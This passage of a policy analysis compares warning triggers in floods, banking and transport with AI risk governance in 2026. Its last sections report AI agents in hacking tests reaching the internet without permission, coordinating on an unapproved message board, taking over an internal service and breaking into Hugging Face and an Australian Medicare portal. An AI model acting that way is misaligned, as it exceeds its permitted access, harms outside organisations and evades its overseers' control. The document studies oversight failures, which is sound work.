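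On 4 July 2020 the forecast reached the readiness threshold, and the UN fund allocated money within four hours. The Centre for Humanitarian Data gives the sum as $5.2 million, divided among three UN agencies. The forecast met the activation trigger on 11 July. On 14 July the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, began sending 4,500 taka, about two weeks' spending on food, to each of 23,434 households. Forecasters expected the river to peak at Bahadurabad on 17 July. In 2019, cash from the same fund did not arrive until 100 days after the flood's peak.

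The agency gave up some coverage for this speed. It had meant to help 40,000 households, but it had time to contract only one mobile-money company, bKash, and could pay only people with a working bKash account. The fund itself was faster still by July 2024, when it released $6.2 million within 16 minutes of the alert, according to South Asia Times' *Early Warning*.

### What early cash achieved

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,803 households on the payment list with 2,235 households without a working account, which the agency had left out. All had been on the same lists of poor families, and all were interviewed by telephone 10 to 12 weeks after the payments. About 59 per cent of households on the payment list had done something to prepare for the flood, compared with 53 per cent of the others, and 21 per cent had moved their livestock to safety,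 against 17 per cent. Households on the payment list also lost somewhat less property.

Children in 84 per cent of these households had eaten at least three meals the day before, compared with 80 per cent in the other group. Adults' diets, borrowing and money from relatives did not differ significantly. In a smaller survey five months after the flood, 29 per cent of households without the cash recalled an adult going a whole day without food during the flood. The share was about 62 per cent lower among households on the payment list. By then the differences in life satisfaction and children's meals had disappeared, but adults on the payment list were eating better.

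Working accounts were not assigned at random. Recipients had slightly more schooling and may have differed in ways the survey did not measure. When Pople and colleagues looked only at people with no schooling, the gains in welfare remained similar, but the effects on preparation and lost property were no longer significant. The study also compares cash with no cash, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from paying early. Only 60 per cent of the households without cash recalled receiving any flood warning, so the payment may also have served as a warning for some families.

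Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same cash payment either within days of a flood's peak or a month or more later. While the second group was still waiting, families paid early scored 2.4 per cent higher on a measure of diet, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. They relied about 7 per cent less on coping methods such as skipping meals. Their score for anxiety and depression was 0.10 standard deviations lower, and their life satisfaction was 0.18 higher. These differences mostly disappeared once both groups had been paid, so early payment spared families some weeks of hardship for the same money but did not leave them better off in the long run.

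The trial is better evidence for the value of responding quickly than for the value of forecasting. In Nepal the first payments went out two days after the flood peaked, so an agency that reacted to the flood itself, with recipient lists and money ready, could have done much the same. The researchers also chose all the recipients beforehand and did not test what happens when an agency follows a forecast and sends money to the wrong villages. In Bangladesh the money did arrive before the peak, but the trial had no comparison group that was paid a few days after it, so the results don't show how much paying before the flood helped.

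Results from other countries are mixed. *The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) studied drought payments in Niger that were triggered by satellite data and made before the season when food runs short. Families who received them were better off before and during that season than families who received aid at the usual time, but not afterwards, and the early money had no discernible effect on how they earned a living. *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* (2023), a randomised trial with 1,450 households in Nigeria, found that early cash led to more protective action than cash after the floods, but not to significantly higher short-term spending. In flooded camps in South Sudan, *Cash and Cohesion in Crisis* (Weiffen, Baliki and colleagues, 2025) found better shelters and less theft and conflict, but no substantial effect on household welfare.

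The effects were modest partly because the payments were small. The payment in the Bangladesh trial was worth $41. Cash also suits forecast-triggered action because little is wasted in a false alarm, since a poor family can still spend the money on food if the flood does not come. Closing a port or cancelling operations because of a false alarm has no such benefit.

### Capital thresholds for American banks

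US bank supervisors have used triggers for longer, and theirs have the force of law. In the 1980s supervisors often let failing savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover. The eventual clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, which requires supervisors to act as a bank's capital falls. Capital is the owners' stake in a bank, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the public fund that insures them. The table simplifies the rules in force in 2008, which also used other ratios.

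| Category | Capital | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% of risk-weighted assets | None |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | The supervisor must take stronger steps, such as making the bank raise capital or accept a merger |
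| Critically undercapitalised | Equity of 2% of total assets or less | The supervisor must generally put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days |

The thresholds may have changed behaviour before banks reached them. The economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks had raised their capital ratios in response to the law. Banking was also recovering in those years, so the law may explain only part of the increase.

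The financial crisis was a harder test of the capital thresholds that trigger action by regulators. More than 300 American banks failed between 2008 and 2010, and in 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the thresholds. Every bank that fell below a threshold and then failed cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of bank assets, these losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had never fallen below one. The auditors concluded that capital is a late indicator because bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually come first. By the time these problems have reduced a bank's capital, the bank may be beyond rescue.

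Three inspectors general reached a similar conclusion that year. They found that supervisors had generally applied the capital rules when they should and had closed critically undercapitalised banks promptly. The law had therefore done much to overcome officials' unwillingness to act, but it made them act on the wrong measurement. Supervisors could also choose to intervene earlier, but the inspectors general found that they used this power inconsistently and were more dependable when the law required them to act.

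### How triggers fail

Late indicators are the easiest to agree on because nobody can dispute them. The famine declaration and bank capital both have the weakness of coming late. WFP reports that in April 2026 the monitoring group for Bangladesh's newer flash flood plan confirmed the trigger on the day a bulletin showed crop fields already under water. The World Bank's pandemic insurance, launched in 2017, could not pay until 12 weeks after the start of an outbreak. It paid about $196 million for COVID-19 in April 2020, when the disease had already spread around the world.

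A disaster can also occur without reaching the threshold that triggers action. The same pandemic insurance paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic that began in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because its terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country. In 2016 a drought left about 6.5 million people in Malawi short of food, but the model behind the government's drought insurance estimated that only about 21,000 were affected. The model assumed that farmers grew slower-maturing maize than most had planted. The insurer corrected the model and paid about $8 million early in 2017. Washington Mutual still counted as well capitalised when supervisors closed it in September 2008, after depositors had withdrawn $16.7 billion in ten days.

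People who would be harmed by an action have a reason to keep the indicator from crossing the threshold that triggers it. In May 2008 the California lender IndyMac received $18 million from its parent company. The bank's supervisor was supposed to enforce a 10 per cent capital threshold, but it let IndyMac record the money as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept reported capital above the threshold. IndyMac failed in July, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $10.7 billion. The Treasury's inspector general later exposed the backdating.

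People who promise to act when a threshold is crossed can also break that promise. Under European Union rules, a budget deficit above 3 per cent of national income starts a procedure that can end in fines. France and Germany both exceeded the limit, and in November 2003 the finance ministers who had to vote on the next step suspended the procedure against them. A threshold is least likely to be enforced when the people responsible for enforcing it would have to pay, or expect to be the next to face a penalty. The Bangladesh plan avoided this problem because the monitoring team did not pay for the response, and the fund had committed the money beforehand.

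Some of these remedies conflict. An earlier indicator gives more time but produces more false alarms, which make it tempting to abandon the promise. Letting officials override a trigger helps when a disaster takes an unexpected form, as in Malawi, but it allows the delay that triggers are meant to prevent. A reasonable compromise is to let officials act before the threshold is reached, but to require written reasons from anyone who wants to hold back afterward.

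### What AI threats share with floods and banks

Triggers work best when the event recurs, people can measure its approach and everyone knows what to do. AI threats meet these conditions unevenly.

| Condition | River floods | Bank failures | AI threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated events | 55 years of water levels at Bahadurabad | Hundreds of failures | Many cases of fraud and computer intrusion; none of the worst predicted harms |
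| Measurable indicator | Water level | Capital, which accountants can dispute | Test results and incident reports, whose link to later harm is uncertain |
| Known remedy | Cash, evacuation | New capital, merger, closure | Repairs and backups for familiar attacks; less agreement on the rest |
| People who can defeat the indicator | None | Managers and lenient supervisors | Developers who train models for the test, and attackers who change methods |

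AI-enabled attacks on hospital networks are the easiest case. A health ministry could use two stages, as in Bangladesh. If independent testers found that a widely available model could carry out a specified kind of intrusion, every hospital would have 30 days to test its backups and install overdue repairs. If an attack of that kind then succeeded anywhere in the country, a reserved budget would pay for emergency staff. The first indicator comes before any harm but may be a false alarm, so it triggers only work that hospitals should do anyway. The second is more reliable but comes only after an attack has succeeded. The ministry would need to update the test often because attackers, unlike floods, can change their methods to get round a defence.

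Hassan checked a flood threshold against 30 years of records, but nobody can do that for an AI-assisted biological attack. Planners would have to derive the threshold from the cost of the action and the loss it might avert, and they could disagree widely about both. They would have better grounds for agreeing on measures that are cheap or that are useful whether or not an attack occurs, such as laboratories that can expand testing quickly, than on a costly step such as withdrawing a model. The capability thresholds that AI developers set for themselves often require such costly steps, and the developer usually both measures the capability and bears the cost.

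## Institutions that assess a danger and have power to act

An AI developer that tests its own model has a reason to conclude that the model is below the threshold, because the developer would bear the cost of a delay. Governments have dealt with similar conflicts of interest in transport, banking and flood defence by giving the assessment to a public body. When these bodies find a danger, some can only advise, some can require others to respond, and some can order action.

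### A duty to answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends ways to prevent more of them. It cannot make rules, a power that belongs to regulators inside the Department of Transportation, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress separated the board from the department in 1975 so that investigators could criticise regulators freely. The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to each recommendation within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it.

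The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations, but some recipients refused for decades. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the board began to press for automatic systems that stop trains before they collide. Congress did not require them on many lines until October 2008, a month after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in December 2020. The NTSB counts more than 150 accidents since 1969 that such systems could have prevented. These accidents killed more than 300 people.

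The rail regulator had a reason for resisting, since it estimated in 2010 that the systems would cost about 20 times as much as their safety benefits were worth. Investigators who don't have to weigh costs will sometimes recommend measures that a regulator can reasonably refuse, but because the regulator has a duty to answer, it must put its refusal on record.

### The power to direct

Before the financial crisis of 2008, the Bank of England published warnings about the banking system but had little power to act on them. In 2013 Parliament gave legal powers to the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC). The FPC can make recommendations to regulators, who must follow them or explain why they have not. It can also order regulators to take measures from a list that Parliament has approved. In July 2015 it directed the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, to make large banks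 hold capital worth at least 3 per cent of their total exposures. The rule took effect in January 2016.

The FPC also sets the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that banks build up in good years and can draw on in bad ones. On 11 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, it immediately cut the buffer from 1 per cent to zero and said this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Lending rose that spring, but the government soon guaranteed many business loans, so it is hard to say how much the cut contributed.

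### Standards with a budget

Dutch law links the assessment of flood defences to a standard and to funding. Since 2017 each stretch of the main defences has had its own legal standard, stated as a yearly probability of flooding. Planners set the standards so that by 2050 nobody behind the defences should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. The standards are stricter where a flood would do more harm. The regional water boards and the national water agency must assess their defences every 12 years.

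The law sets two safety standards for each stretch of flood defence. When a stretch no longer meets the stricter standard, its manager must tell the minister and start planning the repair. The weaker standard is the minimum that the stretch must meet, and the gap between the two leaves time for design and construction. A national fund and the water boards' own taxes pay for the work, so engineers who find a weak dike don't first have to convince a finance ministry of the danger.

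In July 2021 the Meuse reached a record summer flow in the Dutch province of Limburg. The main river defences held and nobody in the Netherlands died, while floods killed more than 180 people in Germany. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the Dutch system performed, because more rain fell on the German valleys. Much of the Dutch damage was along smaller rivers that the national standards do not cover.

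### Fixed steps after an asteroid warning

Astronomers have agreed on what to do when an asteroid might hit the Earth. If an object more than about 10 metres across has at least a 1 per cent chance of impact, the International Asteroid Warning Network notifies governments through the United Nations. If such an object is more than about 50 metres across, a group of space agencies also starts to consider missions to deflect it.

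A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The network issued its notice on 29 January 2025, after the estimated chance that the asteroid would hit the Earth in December 2032 passed 1 per cent. The space agencies met in early February and decided to wait for more observations. The estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February and fell below 0.01 per cent within a week. It is normal for an estimate to rise and then collapse. As astronomers narrow the range of possible paths, the Earth takes up a larger share of that range, so the estimate rises. If further observations put the Earth outside the range, the estimate collapses.

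The steps worked partly because they were cheap, requiring only a notice, some meetings and telescope time. Neither group can order a government to launch a spacecraft, so if the probability had kept rising, whether to pay for a mission would still have been a political decision.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023 although its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had the power to fine it, limit its growth and order it to stop unsafe practices. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the failure seven weeks later.

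Supervisors told Silicon Valley Bank in 2021 that it was badly prepared for depositors to withdraw their money. In August 2022 they lowered their rating of its management and began drafting an agreement to commit it to improvements. They had not finished the draft when the bank failed seven months later. By then it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023 and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

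Barr concluded that supervisors had underestimated some problems and, when they found problems, had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Staff told his reviewers they had felt pressure to collect more evidence before acting and to avoid burdening banks. Barr attributed this pressure to policy under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who disputed the claim. Barr was assessing his own institution, but his central finding was critical of it.

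The bank counted as well capitalised until shortly before it failed, so the capital thresholds that force supervisors to act did not apply. Any earlier action was left to officials' judgement, and they could always justify waiting for more evidence. The Government Accountability Office later asked Congress to consider requiring supervisors to act on warning signs other than low capital.

### What a mandate needs besides law

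Deadlines are one difference between the FPC and the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank. The FPC must reconsider its buffer rate every quarter and publish a record of its meetings, so its members have to defend leaving the rate unchanged. The Fed's supervisors had no deadline for turning an unresolved finding into an order.

Officials who act early also need protection, because their action may look unnecessary afterwards. British law protects Bank of England staff from claims for damages unless they acted in bad faith, but it cannot protect them from criticism. A published threshold for action can help officials answer such criticism. For example, when the danger from asteroid 2024 YR4 vanished, the asteroid network could point to a rule it had adopted years before.

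Institutions must also face consequences for failing to act. When a bank failure causes a large loss to the US deposit insurance fund, an inspector general must examine how supervisors handled the bank. But punishing people for the outcome can go too far. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over reassurances before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. An appeal court cleared the scientists two years later. Experts who fear prison for a missed disaster have a reason to warn too often, and hindsight bias can affect a judge who knows the outcome. It is fairer, and probably more useful, to ask whether officials met their deadlines and recorded sound reasons for their decisions.

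### AI bodies in December 2026

Most public bodies that assess AI risks can advise or demand information. The table shows what each body or law allowed in early December 2026.

| Body or law | What it allows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Advice, based on models that developers share voluntarily | Tests models before release |
| US centre for AI standards | Advice, based on voluntary testing | No longer publishes its test reports |
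| California's SB 53 | The state can require safety plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state can require safety plans and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois law | The state can require yearly independent audits | Audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can restrict them and fine developers | Has sent requests for information |

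Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call AISI highly effective and credit its tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but note that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that nothing obliges a developer to act if AISI's assessment of a model differs from the developer's own. The ten gaps the committee lists in British safeguards include the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment.

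British ministers have so far provided money faster than powers. In October they announced another £120 million for AISI (AFP, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). They also promised to consider how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses under a planned cyber security law (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). After AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), he committed to pushing for major safeguards before the G20 summit of November 2027. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who thinks it took the letter and a cyberattack on a government department to engage him. An adviser with access to a prime minister can therefore have influence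 without legal power, but that influence depends on who holds the office and what else is in the news.

The US centre is in a weaker position. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and no permanent head, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. In August the White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but companies take part by choice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the text was still secret the next month.

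Congress has several proposals for stronger powers. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One would require approval before any advanced model is released, which they say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the White House has more control over releases than its written powers suggest, but there are no published rules that a company or a court could check.

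A fourth bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a developer to slow or shut down a system. Defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to customers and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model. Democrats won both houses in November, and in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect them to take up AI, though in what form is unclear.

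State laws go further than federal ones. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that New York's law allows 72 hours to report safety incidents. Tam adds in *United States* that Illinois will require independent audits. These laws help officials learn of a danger, but the main duties in California and New York are to plan, publish and report. Neither state requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. China requires providers of many public AI services to register them and pass a security assessment before release, but according to Zhang and colleagues, Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security flaws rather than catastrophes.

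The EU has the broadest powers in the table. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

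In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the two companies' voluntary documents about their agents' break-ins insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover a model still in testing, but a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* answered that the Act applies once such a model gets out and affects the EU market. The Commission had announced no restriction or fine over these incidents by early December, so the office's stronger powers remained untested.

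Few countries have even the reporting stage in place. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Should the assessor hold the power?

An assessor whose findings can block a product will come under pressure to change them. The US centre shows how this might happen. According to AP, officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear the administration will alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Critics have these fears even though the centre cannot order anything, so withholding power from an assessor does not prevent political pressure. A legal duty to publish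 findings, and a director whom ministers cannot easily dismiss, would protect an assessor better.

Regulators can also come to depend on the companies they oversee. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. After one crashed in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency had the power to ground the fleet, but it issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. A second crash, in March 2019, killed 157 people.

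Developers may also share less with an assessor that can punish them. Companies voluntarily let AISI see unreleased models, and they could share less with it if its tests led to orders. Virkkunen said in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. That is reasonable, but it gives companies a reason not to disclose dangers they have found.

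According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the Commons committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, AISI to supply the evidence and a separate regulator to enforce the limits. The regulator could pause dangerous training, prohibit a release or suspend a service. This resembles the American arrangement for transport and has the same weakness, because one organisation must pass its finding to another, which may do nothing. Setting a deadline for the regulator to act or explain publicly why it has not would reduce that risk.

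Compulsory disclosure could also address the worry about candour. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. The law can also make it less risky to be honest. The EU's code of practice for AI developers does not treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, and American law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages. Such protections should cover only the act of reporting, because developers would have less reason to prevent incidents if the conduct behind them were also protected.

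### Criteria for escalating AI incidents

A body with power to act still needs to know which incidents call for action. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order. The first two are whether AI contributed to the incident and whether existing law excludes it, as it may for military uses. Three kinds of event then go straight to escalation, even if nobody has yet been harmed: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control. For other incidents, the assessor checks whether several share a cause and should count as one, and how severe the harm is. The remaining criteria cover cross-border harm, irreversible harm and near misses. The possible outcomes are escalating the incident for international coordination,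 issuing an alert or discarding the incident.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented cases, escalating five, issuing alerts for two and discarding three. Sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok would have scored too low individually, but they met the threshold when the assessors counted them together.

The exercise also exposed gaps in existing law. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and by then it may be too late to prevent further harm. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the International Health Regulations, which require a report of even a single case of smallpox. They also note that some harms, such as the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users, have no clear start. For those they suggest copying banks, which track fraud losses and escalate when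 the losses exceed a set tolerance. Regulators would first have to agree on categories of harm and collect enough data to establish what is normal.

The test is a useful first check, but it does not measure how accurate the criteria are. The researchers tested their own criteria on cases they had chosen, and other assessors might have classified those cases differently. The cases included too few minor incidents to estimate how many false alarms the criteria would produce.

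### A register of planned responses

Classifying an incident does not settle who should do what next. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government create an AI emergency unit, place inspectors inside AI companies, decide in advance what would trigger its plans, and hold regular drills. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a Scenario Response Registry to extend such planning beyond government.

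A public authority would keep the registry, and an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. AI developers, cloud computing companies, operators of power grids and hospitals, and government agencies would each file a plan in a standard form. Each plan would state what would make the organization act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans. For example, a hospital group might plan to disconnect from a cloud service during an attack, while the cloud company's plan assumes its customers will stay connected.

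Mengesha argues that organisations invest too little in such preparations because they pay for them while everyone benefits. Uncertainty about what others will do makes this worse. He cites experiments on climate agreements in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the dangerous threshold was. To encourage good plans, the authority could offer access to public computing or government contracts. It could also require a bond, which a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

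One objection is that nobody could force participants to carry out their plans, and that rival companies and countries would not reveal theirs. Mengesha replies that a small scheme with willing members would still reduce uncertainty, and that it could restrict access to sensitive filings. He accepts that companies might file plans they cannot carry out, that officials might mistake the paperwork for readiness, and that companies or agencies might influence the choice of scenarios. The bond would also need an independent judge to decide whether the trigger had been met, because otherwise the company would decide whether to forfeit its own money.

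A register would probably have shown before 2020 that nobody could produce the UK's national plan for SARS. It would not by itself have made the health department carry out the actions officials had already written down from Exercise Alice. To prevent that kind of failure, the authority would need to run drills without notice, publish which plans failed and set dates for fixing them.

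## AI warnings from 2023 to 2026 and the actions that followed

Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have warned about three AI threats in particular: people using AI to carry out cyber attacks, AI agents acting outside their permitted limits, and AI helping with biological weapons. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, without a person directing each step. The first warning and the first responses can now be dated for all three threats.

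### AI-aided cyber attacks

In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tried to measure how fast the threat was growing. It gave models hacking tasks, worked out how long a human expert would need for each, and calculated the length of task a model could complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's first public overview of such trends came out on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025).

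*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 AISI had cut its internal estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. When AISI published that figure in May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already far exceeded both the earlier trend and the revised one. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or 39 months at the earlier rate and 23 months at the revised one. Yet less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview could complete all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. Six tasks are too few to show how far ahead of the trend it was, and AISI did not know whether the two models had started a new trend.

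AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave more detail in April. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a person 20 hours, the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack. But the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

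AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep good logs. That advice would have been sound at either doubling rate, so the better estimate was of little use to a hospital with overdue updates. It could be more useful to a government deciding how quickly to build a new defence. ITPro's news summary *AI is getting better at security* reports that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national cyber defence that may take five years. Even at the slower rate, the length of task would double seven times in that period.

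Attackers had meanwhile begun to use these abilities. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful intrusions. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay in an AI policy newsletter, says that the largest response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. On that account, the American response was a Type B failure, because officials had a specific public warning and did little.

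The warning about Mythos Preview was more successful. Airbus Protect (2026), a security consultancy, notes that Anthropic limited the model to a small group of defensive partners. This gave the partners some time to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The NCSC also published advice on using AI to find vulnerabilities. In October, the Australian government took down several websites and urgently repaired them after researchers abroad used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

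### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, with some safeguards switched off. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. The dates in the table come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

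| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using an unapproved message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | Security leaders did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | On-call staff | A security alert came from agents in a hacking test, who were using the message board | Advised that the test need not stop |
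| 5 July | Incident responders | Agents had taken control of an internal software service | Shut the service down, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI staff | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Security staff | A new alert led to evidence that OpenAI's own agents were involved | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

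On 21 July, OpenAI told the public about the attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

The break-in came 46 days after the first unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed, and OpenAI could stop a test within about a day. Lead time was much longer than response time, so a better forecast would have added little. The handling of the May sightings was a Type A failure, because the people who could have acted either did not hear about them or did not learn why they mattered. The decision on 27 June was a Type B failure, because on-call staff had an alert, traced it to its source and let the test continue. On 5 July the responders acted, but they treated the problem as compromised software. General Short made a similar mistake in 1941, when he prepared for sabotage rather than an air raid.

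Even a small chance of a break-in at another company justified pausing the test on 27 June, because a pause would have done much less harm than a break-in. The decision to continue may still look worse in hindsight than it was, since continuing was a reasonable habit if staff had seen many similar alerts turn out to be harmless. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes a failure to notice some signs and to act on others.

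METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, wrote an independent 91-page report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. So nobody outside the company has published an equally detailed account of the decisions in May and June. As with the first Pearl Harbor inquiries, the terms of the investigation affected whose conduct the investigators could judge.

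### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website. The site was a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and the agent retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government gave parliament on 23 November.

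| Period | Days | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 | Neither OpenAI's staff nor the Australian government had noticed |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach but had not told the government |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | Services Australia, which runs the portal, had OpenAI's email, confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline |

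OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, and agency staff found it a day and a half later. The agency rated the incident low-impact and focused on checking and repairing the flaw. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon, someone in the responsible minister's office had texted the agency to ask whether it had involved the institute, adding that "we will get asked when they were advised".

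Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he complained about OpenAI's delay and promised to investigate why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovering the breach and giving notice of it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had also waited for more evidence. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

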